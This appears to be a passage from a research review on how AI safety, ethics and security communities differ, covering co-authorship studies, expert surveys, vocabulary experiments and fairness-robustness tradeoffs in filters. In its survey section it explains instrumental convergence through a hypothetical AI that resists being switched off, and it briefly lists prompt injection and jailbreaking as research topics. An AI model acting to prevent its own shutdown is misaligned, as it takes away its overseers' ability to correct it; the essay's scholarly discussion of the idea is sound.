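Shuffling the labels makes "safety" and "ethics" arbitrary sets of people, yet the same top 1 per cent of authors still carry 52.9 per cent of the chains between the two sets. Most routes between any two groups run through the best-connected authors, much as most connecting flights run through a few large airports. Only about five percentage points of the top authors' actual share are related to safety and ethics. The lower figures for redrawn links show that the real network is more centralised than the number of co-authors each author has would imply,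 but this centralisation is also a property of the whole network.

The table also does not support the claim that connections between the fields are exceptionally fragile. Roytburg and Miller write that removing the best-connected authors makes connectivity fall much faster than in the null models, but the top 5 per cent's share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with redrawn links. They also stress that the top 1 per cent's share drops to zero after 100 removals. The same happens in both null models, and it is to be expected because the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people.

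The abstract wrongly attributes more than 85 per cent of bridging connections to "just 5% of papers". The underlying figure, 88.1 per cent, is for the top 5 per cent of authors. The error appeared in the preprint and remains in the version Roytburg and Miller published in 2026. Anyone who relied on the abstract would look for a few hundred crucial papers that the study never identified.

### Whose "safety" the network measures

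The word "safety" causes problems even for people trying to measure the separation. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, nine of which Roytburg and Miller also studied. It defined safety narrowly, following the frameworks of the leading AI companies, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. It put papers on the general reliability of ordinary models in a separate class.

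Silva and Oduro then looked up 4,317 of the papers Roytburg and Miller had classified in their own results. They had given the same label to 81.1 per cent of the papers Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but to only 27.3 per cent of those called safety. They had put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning.

Neither study is wrong, because each applied its own definition, but the result changes what the 83.1 per cent refers to. Many of the safety researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network work on topics such as uncertainty estimates or robustness to noisy data. They didn't sign the 2023 letters about extinction, and they may have no quarrel with ethics researchers. The two camps that argued in public could be further apart or closer together than the network suggests.

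Silva and Oduro also give reason to doubt the common explanation that the fields are separate because their researchers attend different conferences. On their definitions, 97.1 per cent of safety papers and 65.8 per cent of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, and most of this growth was at conferences where ethics researchers were already publishing. But these conferences are so large that researchers can attend the same one without meeting. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,286 papers for its main track in 2025.

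The two fields differ more persistently in what they count as evidence. Almost 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 68.5 per cent of the ethics papers. Data from human participants appeared in 1.1 per cent of safety papers and 9.8 per cent of ethics papers, and audits in 0.4 and 4.9 per cent respectively. Silva and Oduro also found that 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. Part of that last gap comes from their definition of ethics as research on the harms that AI does to people and groups.

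### Four ways of dealing with the other field

People can write separately and still engage with one another's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure whether AI safety and ethics researchers do this, using 3,555 papers, about half from each field. For ethics, they took every paper from FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they combined an existing collection of safety papers with the publications of 35 laboratories, research groups and individual researchers.

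Papers can be sorted into four modes by how directly they engage with the other field's concerns and how far they integrate material from both fields.

| | Little integration | Much integration |
|---|---|---|
| Little engagement | Disengagement: 3,392 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| Direct engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

A typical disengaged paper tests whether a ranking of candidates is fair and never mentions AI safety. One coexisting paper asked members of the public to help write a language model's rules. It used methods from both fields but barely addressed safety researchers' main worries. Confrontational papers try to discredit the other side, and one warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". Bridging papers set out where the fields disagree and look for work they could do together.

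Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Most of these are narrow technical or empirical studies whose authors had no particular reason to bring up the other field, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the mode in general terms as deliberate. The study gives no baseline for how often papers in one specialty normally discuss a neighbouring one. If the usual figure is 2 per cent, safety and ethics researchers engage with each other more than most researchers in neighbouring specialties do.

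Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics collection and six from safety. Häggström noticed the same imbalance in calls for silence. More bridging papers came from safety (38) than from ethics (21).

Part of this contrast may come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the two collections. The safety collection includes several governance and policy institutes, where comparing risks is part of the job. It excludes blogs and forums, where safety researchers do much of their arguing and would be more likely to show any contempt for ethics. The 26 papers are fewer than 2 per cent of the ethics collection, so open hostility is rare even there. Much of the dispute in these papers is a factual disagreement about how capable AI can become.

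### Shared problems and the missing work on robustness

The two fields share more problems than one would expect from the 95.4 per cent figure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list seven that both work on: opaque models, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of training data, changes in the data a system receives, and malicious use.

Benchmarks are the clearest case. An ethics paper in the collection argues that many of them lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. A safety paper finds that probes meant to detect whether a model's internal state represents a statement as true may detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a "not". Both papers object that a test may not measure what it is said to measure. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters of those from each field raised this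 kind of concern about evidence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of abstracts over time and found that it is becoming more similar across the fields, mainly because safety abstracts have moved towards the language of ethics. They caution that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent change.

Robustness is the exception. About 20 per cent of the disengaged papers address it as a technical problem, but none of the 59 bridging papers do, when the same rate would have produced about twelve. This is surprising, since security, safety and fairness researchers can all write robustness as the same formula.

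The count of zero bridging papers is unlikely to be a fluke, but it depends on how "bridging" is defined. One paper in the collection combines robustness, fairness and causality in a single measure, but it was classed as coexistence because it discusses ethics only in its motivation. The choice of conferences also matters. Hashimoto and colleagues presented their method for protecting the worst-off group at ICML, while the ethics half of the collection covers only FAccT and AIES. The people who carry robustness methods between fields seem to be technical researchers who borrow the mathematics without discussing what divides the fields. This is still a form of contact, but it doesn't change the vocabulary the fields use.

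A language model scored the papers to sort them into modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked its scores against human judgments on 272 papers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and reconsidered. The model may have pointed out things they had missed, but people are also more likely to give an answer after reading an argument for it. The initial figures are therefore a better guide to how closely an independent reader would agree with the model.

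Errors of this size barely affect the share of disengaged papers, but they could greatly change the counts for the rarer modes. If the rare modes contained twice as many papers, about 91 per cent of all papers would still be disengaged. But if the model mislabelled just 2 per cent of the papers it called disengaged, 68 of them belong in other modes, which is more than the 59 bridging papers it found. That count, and the finding about robustness that rests on it, are therefore much less secure than the finding that most papers stick to their own field.

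### Where security went

None of these studies has a separate group for security. Roytburg and Miller list jailbreaking, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and red teaming as safety keywords, and data privacy as an ethics keyword. Their instructions to the language model exclude protection against traditional cybersecurity threats. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also put adversarial attacks under safety. In Silva and Oduro's results, papers on red teaming and adversarial robustness make up a quarter of all safety papers.

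This hides the third community and can also make the other two appear to be in contact when they are not. Silva and Oduro's rules class an attack that extracts training data from a large language model as safety, and a training method that protects privacy as ethics. A security researcher who published the attack and then the defence would appear to have moved from safety to ethics, despite having worked only in security. Some of the mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's study may be such researchers. The study includes 112 papers from the security conference SaTML, and almost half of what Silva and Oduro class as ethics at NeurIPS and ICML is about privacy.

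*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best separate count of AI security papers. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 review articles from leading security conferences and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Of these, 629 had appeared at AI conferences and 279 at security conferences, with the rest in preprints and elsewhere.

The reviews that security researchers write for one another draw on AI conferences more than twice as often as on security conferences, so these researchers are hardly cut off from machine learning in general. But security conferences published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI conferences published 1.1. A safety researcher who reads only NeurIPS and ICML would therefore see a more even mix of attack and defence papers than one who reads USENIX Security. Roytburg and Miller's twelve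 conferences include none of the four main security conferences, so their network would miss most of the 279 papers.

Zhang did not measure links to safety or fairness, and no study seems to have mapped them. An older survey, *AI safety* (2020), searched separately for adversarial examples, privacy, fairness, AI ethics and AI safety. The labels have changed since then. The survey's search for "AI ethics" included papers on existential risk and superintelligence, which every study described here would now count as safety.

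### What co-authorship leaves out

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, not citations. They chose it because it shows direct collaboration, and they warn that their results measure social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless cites them as having found "high degrees of citation homophily" in both fields, and uses this to argue that conferences should form separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research.

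A safety researcher could read every FAccT paper, change a training method because of one, and never co-author a paper with anyone from that community. In the co-authorship network, this person would appear as isolated as someone who had never heard of FAccT. The ambassadors that Collins and colleagues describe would also be nearly invisible unless they published with their hosts.

Co-authorship can also make researchers seem to understand one another better than they do. One author may run the attacks and another the fairness tests, each writing a section that the other barely follows. They could easily finish the paper without noticing that they mean different things by a word such as "robust".

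It also matters whether findings from one field reach researchers in another, especially when safety methods affect people unequally. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, disadvantage racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety teams use these tools, but the papers presented the results as ethics. Co-authorship records cannot show whether the people who build such filters read the papers.

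Citations would be better evidence, since they at least show that someone knew of a paper, but they would not show that the person had understood it or that its authors would accept how it was used. The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", so a citation network would count the letter as a link between safety and ethics, even though the paper's authors rejected it.

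## What researchers and practitioners say when asked

Surveys and interviews can give some idea of whether researchers understand the vocabulary of a community they never write with, which publication records can't show. People can say which terms they know and which risks worry them.

### A central term that few experts knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

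Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the thesis that some goals, such as staying switched on, help with nearly every final goal. For example, a robot built only to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it the goal of survival.

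Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low, because another 16 per cent knew a little about it and some of the remaining 63 per cent had heard the term but knew nothing more.

The gap looks less alarming when compared with knowledge of machine learning terms. About 43 per cent knew equally little about empirical risk minimisation, the standard principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The safety researchers, in turn, knew some of these terms less well than their colleagues did.

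Just over half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least one respondent in seven accepted something close to its conclusion without knowing the term.

### Tools and agents

Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements, and describes two worldviews in their answers, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

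The correlations show that the beliefs go together, but they don't show that experts fall into two camps, because they would look much the same if opinion ranged evenly from relaxed to alarmed. The safety researchers did differ from the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. But every average reported for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so it seems only seven of them answered these questions.

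The survey's most reassuring result is that 77 per cent of respondents (78 in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to look into it, so the 77 per cent is a poor measure of how alarmed respondents were.

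Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society", such as rising inequality. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. Both could have agreed with a safety researcher that catastrophic risks deserve concern while thinking of something closer to what fairness researchers study. That would be the kind of false agreement that Lasser-Chere and colleagues call a counterfeit boundary object.

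### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also associated with taking catastrophic risks more seriously, but the correlation was only 0.23, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Field exaggerates in calling the link between familiarity and concern strong.

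Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who find a risk far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Or both the vocabulary and the worry could come from joining a community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how the safety community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises its findings as close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Someone who enters the field this way could easily learn the term "instrumental convergence" and come to fear extinction around the same time.

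The seven safety researchers account for part of the gap in the survey. Their average answer on turning AI off was so low that none of them could have agreed with the statement. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20. The new figure would still be well below 41, but it would rest on about 20 people's answers.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, which fits poorly with the idea that sceptics are mainly uninformed. But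 the experiment was too weak to settle the question, because the reading took less than five minutes, only about 22 people read each text, and a warning about AI doesn't necessarily teach the concepts that the survey asked about.

Studies of attacks on AI leave the same doubt about cause and effect. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that those who already knew about machine learning security perceived the threats differently. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. But ten of their 12 respondents had worked in machine learning, which left only two for comparison.

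### Similar worries, different evidence

A newer survey found much more agreement about risk. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They grouped respondents by type of work: technical, sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), governance or normative. Respondents rated four risks, including the erosion of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. The groups broadly agreed on how severe the risks were, but governance researchers thought they were more imminent than the other groups did.

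Recruitment probably explains much of the contrast with Field. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the communities together. A safety researcher who considers fairness a distraction, or a fairness researcher who considers extinction risk imaginary, has little reason to attend. The survey therefore shows that people who already mix can agree about risk, but it doesn't show whether mixing caused the agreement.

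Even these researchers differed over what counts as good evidence. Bo and colleagues asked them to rate methods that study people, such as testing a remedy on users, and methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks. For serious present-day risks, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods that study people 0.74 points higher than the others, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. For serious but distant risks such as extinction, the estimates imply that the technical researchers' preference for these methods shrank to less than 0.1 points.

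Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration across disciplines. One worried that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained of "an obsession with scaling" and insisted that one can learn a lot from ten people. Both sides know what an interview study is but disagree about how much it proves, so a glossary would not end this dispute.

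Respondents felt lack of time more than problems with vocabulary or method. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as barriers to research with people, compared with 1.6 for uncertainty about methods. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned an experiment on how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000, but had to give it up after losing a grant.

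Surveys can also mislead if their questions use a word that the groups understand differently. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) analyses, without interviews, how disciplines use the word "fairness" and how this confused the argument over COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called the program biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

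Both sides had their numbers broadly right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can meet both standards at once. Mulligan and colleagues attribute the rancour partly to people not saying which standard they were using. A survey that asked experts only whether COMPAS was fair would have recorded a disagreement without showing whether they disagreed about the program or about what "fair" means.

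### How much a standard taxonomy is worth

Security specialists have tried to estimate the value of sorting out their own vocabulary. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts added to the list and rated each project's importance. Seven others estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it. They then calculated:

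cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Experts' ratings put a standard taxonomy of AI security terms ninth in the published list of the ten most cost-effective projects. It was tenth on the raw scores, but the published list leaves out a higher-scoring project that appears in the list of the most important projects. The taxonomy did not make the list of the most important projects. Its importance score was 15.2, while the project in tenth place scored 35.2.

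Even the taxonomy's place among the cost-effective projects depended on one expert's rating. Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts for as much as ten 4s. Only one set of ratings fits their published average and spread for the taxonomy: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the 5 had been a 4, the taxonomy's importance score would have dropped to 6.2 and its cost-effectiveness from 0.51 to about 0.21, below background checks for laboratory staff, which scored 0.48.

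The agenda gives examples of unclear terms. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack or the effects of AI on national security, and "alignment" can mean alignment with one user's wishes or with the values of society. But specialists wrote the chapter with these examples from their own knowledge after the ranking, and Gekker and colleagues do not report what the interviewees or workshop participants said about terminology. The workshop participants came from cybersecurity, AI policy and national security, so their ratings provide little evidence of what fairness researchers would gain from a common taxonomy.

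The chapter proposes a large survey of how researchers, policymakers and practitioners use key terms. This would fill a gap, since Field asked people how well they knew certain terms but not what they meant by them.

### Knowing about attacks and defending against them

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 industry organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They found that many security analysts wrongly expected popular machine learning software to be secure against attacks on models.

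*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people who build machine learning systems or prepare data for them. The researchers recruited on a freelancing site and did not mention security, to avoid attracting people already interested in it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning. One considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

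Some people who had heard of attacks that fool models misjudged the threat. One, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's systems to fool them. An attacker can often work out a misleading input just by sending queries and studying the answers. Another invited colleagues to break a model with any input they liked and offered a treat to anyone who succeeded. This is a sensible way to find odd cases, but colleagues typing in strange values are unlikely to find the inputs that an attacker would compute.

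Mink and colleagues found that a detailed discussion during the interview cleared up such misconceptions. People also described obstacles that discussion could not remove. Deadlines were short, nobody had clear responsibility for protecting the models, and some defences make a model less accurate. A defence contractor thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

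Just over half of these practitioners knew about adversarial machine learning, but only one of the 21 had put a defence in place. Conversely, Bieringer and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that eight of their 15 interviewees mentioned a measure that protects models against attack, but that people had often built it in as a routine part of the system and did not connect it with security.

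If practitioners in industry can so easily know a term without acting on the danger it describes, researchers may do the same. None of these studies followed its participants afterwards, so they can't show whether a researcher who learns another community's terms goes on to study different risks.

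## What controlled experiments show

Surveys can show that people who know different terms also hold different opinions, but not which causes which. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups different vocabularies and observe how they work together. Other experiments test two accusations that the AI communities make against one another: that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, and that one community's remedies worsen another's problems.

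### Merging two private codes

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) asked why so many company mergers disappoint. They suspected that each firm develops a shorthand that makes it efficient on its own but hard to combine with another firm.

In one experiment, students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon worked in pairs, and everyone had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round one student, the "manager", learned which eight photographs to pick and in what order, and had to describe them so that the other student, the "employee", could do the same. The faster they finished, the more both earned. Each pair played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

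Their descriptions soon shrank. One pair began with a long description of two men and a woman looking at charts on computers, and later just said "PowerPoint". Other groups called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were taking, because someone in it looked like him.

Weber and Camerer then merged each pair with another. One student in each merged group became the permanent manager and described photographs to two employees at once, a former partner and a newcomer from the other pair. The fourth student took no further part.

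| Stage | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 seconds |

All 11 merged groups slowed down at first. Even the former partners, who already knew the manager's code, initially took nearly two minutes a round because they had to wait while the manager explained things to the newcomer. Having three members probably didn't cause the slowdown, since five control groups that had three from the start worked as fast as the pairs.

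Before the merger, the students saw both pairs' times and guessed how long the merged group would take on average. The pairs had been taking 52 seconds. The students' mean guess was 69 seconds, but the merged groups averaged 86, so the slowdown was twice as large as they had expected.

They also tended to blame one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, employees gave their old partner, now the manager, 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, although they recognised that the newcomer had the harder task. Newcomers were harsher, giving the new manager 4.8 after giving their former partners 6.7. In one session, the manager wanted a picture that his or her pair had called "coffee mugs" and the newcomer's pair had called "cupboard in back". When the newcomer asked whether there was a cupboard, the manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

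The evidence of blame is weaker than the evidence of delay. The managers' preference for their old partners could have been due to chance. The newcomers had rated their former partners just after their fastest rounds, so the drop in their ratings may partly reflect a worse experience rather than blame.

A later experiment let people choose whether to join a merged group (Feiler and Camerer, 2010, *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*). Participants named the extra payment they would want for joining, and the two lowest bidders joined. On average, the bids implied a fairly accurate estimate of the earnings lost by joining, but the people who joined were too optimistic. Suppose joining costs $5 in lost earnings, and five people guess $2, $4, $5, $6 and $8. The average guess is right, but the two lowest bidders expect to lose only $3 on average.

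The two studies differ on whether people in general underestimate how hard it is to understand each other, perhaps because participants made guesses in one and bids in the other. But if research works like Feiler and Camerer's auction, joint projects between AI communities will attract the people who most underestimate how long this takes.

### From photographs to research fields

*Organizational codes in the lab* (Camerer and Weber, 2003) compares the method to studying genetics with fruit flies, which breed fast enough to observe over many generations. Real jargon takes years to develop. Weber and Camerer consider their test conservative, since a real organisation's culture contains far more than names for 16 pictures. That is reasonable for the main finding, because if students who have known a code for less than a day struggle to explain it to a newcomer, researchers who have used theirs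 for a decade probably do too.

The speed of the recovery applies less well to AI researchers. The merged groups nearly regained their old pace within ten rounds, but they had only a few pictures to name and talked constantly. Safety and fairness researchers who meet at a yearly conference get far less practice.

The students' misunderstandings were also easier to notice. Their codes used different words for the same photograph, much as "transparency" and "interpretability" refer to overlapping problems. A newcomer who heard "coffee mugs" and didn't recognise the picture knew at once that something was wrong. But when a fairness researcher calls a model "robust", a security researcher may not notice that the word has a different meaning. To study that kind of misunderstanding, an experimenter would have to teach two pairs the same word for different photographs, and measure wrong choices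 as well as time taken.

The students also agreed about what they were looking for, since the experimenter had chosen the right photographs and everyone earned more by finding them quickly. The experiment shows that a difference in vocabulary can slow people down even when they have no dispute about facts or values. It can't show how much of the trouble between the AI communities comes from vocabulary.

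Camerer and Weber's unfinished draft also has tentative results on how groups should make a code. Groups in which one person invented all the names earned more than groups that took turns, but their members were less satisfied. In a follow-up, the groups that had taken turns gave more to a common fund. A glossary written by a single body might likewise be more coherent but less popular. Groups with strong shared habits also did worse in new situations, which is a reason to be cautious about standardizing AI terms while the systems are still changing.

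### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which defends discussion of existential risk, quotes it as an example of critics wanting to push the subject aside.

Critics give several accounts of how talk of extinction might take attention from bias, misinformation and other present harms. One is that it makes AI sound powerful and so attracts investment and hype, which distract from complaints about existing products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm about extinction, and that more hype would not necessarily mean less attention to present harms.

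In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person read either five news headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines covered AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

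The warnings worked as warnings. On a five-point scale, they raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on views of present harms were smaller or less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, first measured | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
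| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it is in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce. The −0.42 is what the critics would predict, but its corrected p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger Study 3 did not replicate the drop. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely there.

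The two results differ by more than chance would easily explain, and the studies used different designs. People in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, whereas people in Study 3 rated every statement. A full list may give a more reliable measure, but it also reminds people of harms they might otherwise have forgotten, and the critics worry about that forgetting.

People worried more about present harms than about extinction, whatever they had read. They rated AI as more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them, but rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Concern rose when messages dealt with harms in people's own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.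 The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise the public, and these are mostly not the harms that fairness researchers study.

Speculation can make people think of more kinds of present-day harm. In the experiment reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants listed possible harms from imagined uses of medical AI, and the researchers sorted the answers into 17 types taken from Shelby and colleagues. Almost 80 per cent of the control group's answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy. By the study's measure of diversity, the control group's answers were equivalent to an even spread across five types, compared with 13 for people who read and discussed stories about the technology. These stories were about healthcare, though, and a story about extinction might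 not have the same effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the distraction charge as a claim about public opinion, at least in the short run. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them in support of the opposite view, but they are weaker evidence for that, because the increases in concern about present harms mostly faded in Study 3. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the cautious claim that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

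But fairness researchers worry at least as much about money, jobs and regulators' time. These are limited, whereas a survey respondent can rate every risk ten out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. Researchers could test this directly by showing half of a group of grant reviewers warnings about extinction, then asking all of them to divide a fixed sum.

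### When one remedy creates another problem

Experiments have found that the communities' remedies can conflict. The standard defence against attacks on image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures to the training data so that the model learns to resist such changes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that the categories that were already hard to recognise fared worst under this defence. With ordinary training, a classifier made few mistakes on any kind of object, but an attacker could fool it every time. Adversarial training made it harder to fool, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and also gave cats and dogs less protection from attack.

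The result for cats and dogs only hinted at what might happen to people. The same concern arose over privacy. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov studied differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. During training, it caps each example's influence and adds random noise. Examples from small groups tend to need more influence, because the model has few others like them to learn from. When trained this way, a program that guessed gender from faces lost more accuracy on Black faces than on white ones.

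Measures that make a model fairer can also make it easier to attack, as Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. A key reason they identified is that these measures can leave inputs closer to the boundary between a classifier's categories, where an attacker can more easily push them across. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that the group a fairness measure is meant to help may be the one that becomes easier to attack.

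Both conflicts can be eased. Tran and colleagues proposed a method that reduces the one they described. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusted the strength of the practice attacks for each category, and improved accuracy on the worst-performing category by 5 to 10 per cent compared with other methods. Developers could make this adjustment only after someone had measured each category separately.

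### Filters that mistake dialect for danger

Companies use automatic filters to catch abuse and dangerous requests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In a 2021 study, a popular toxicity filter scored many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The problem has persisted. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used filter scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English. Companies set the threshold that determines whether a higher score gets a post removed, which Ghimire considers the more worrying part.

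*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for programs that generate images from text. A language model rewrote 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. Two of the filters failed in opposite ways. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, raised more false alarms in several dialects, while OpenAI's moderation tool raised almost none but missed more harmful prompts.

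| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's tool caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

Kim and colleagues tested whether filters simply react to unfamiliar text. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a program that compares texts. The errors barely changed NSFW-T's rate of false alarms, so something about the dialects themselves triggered the filter.

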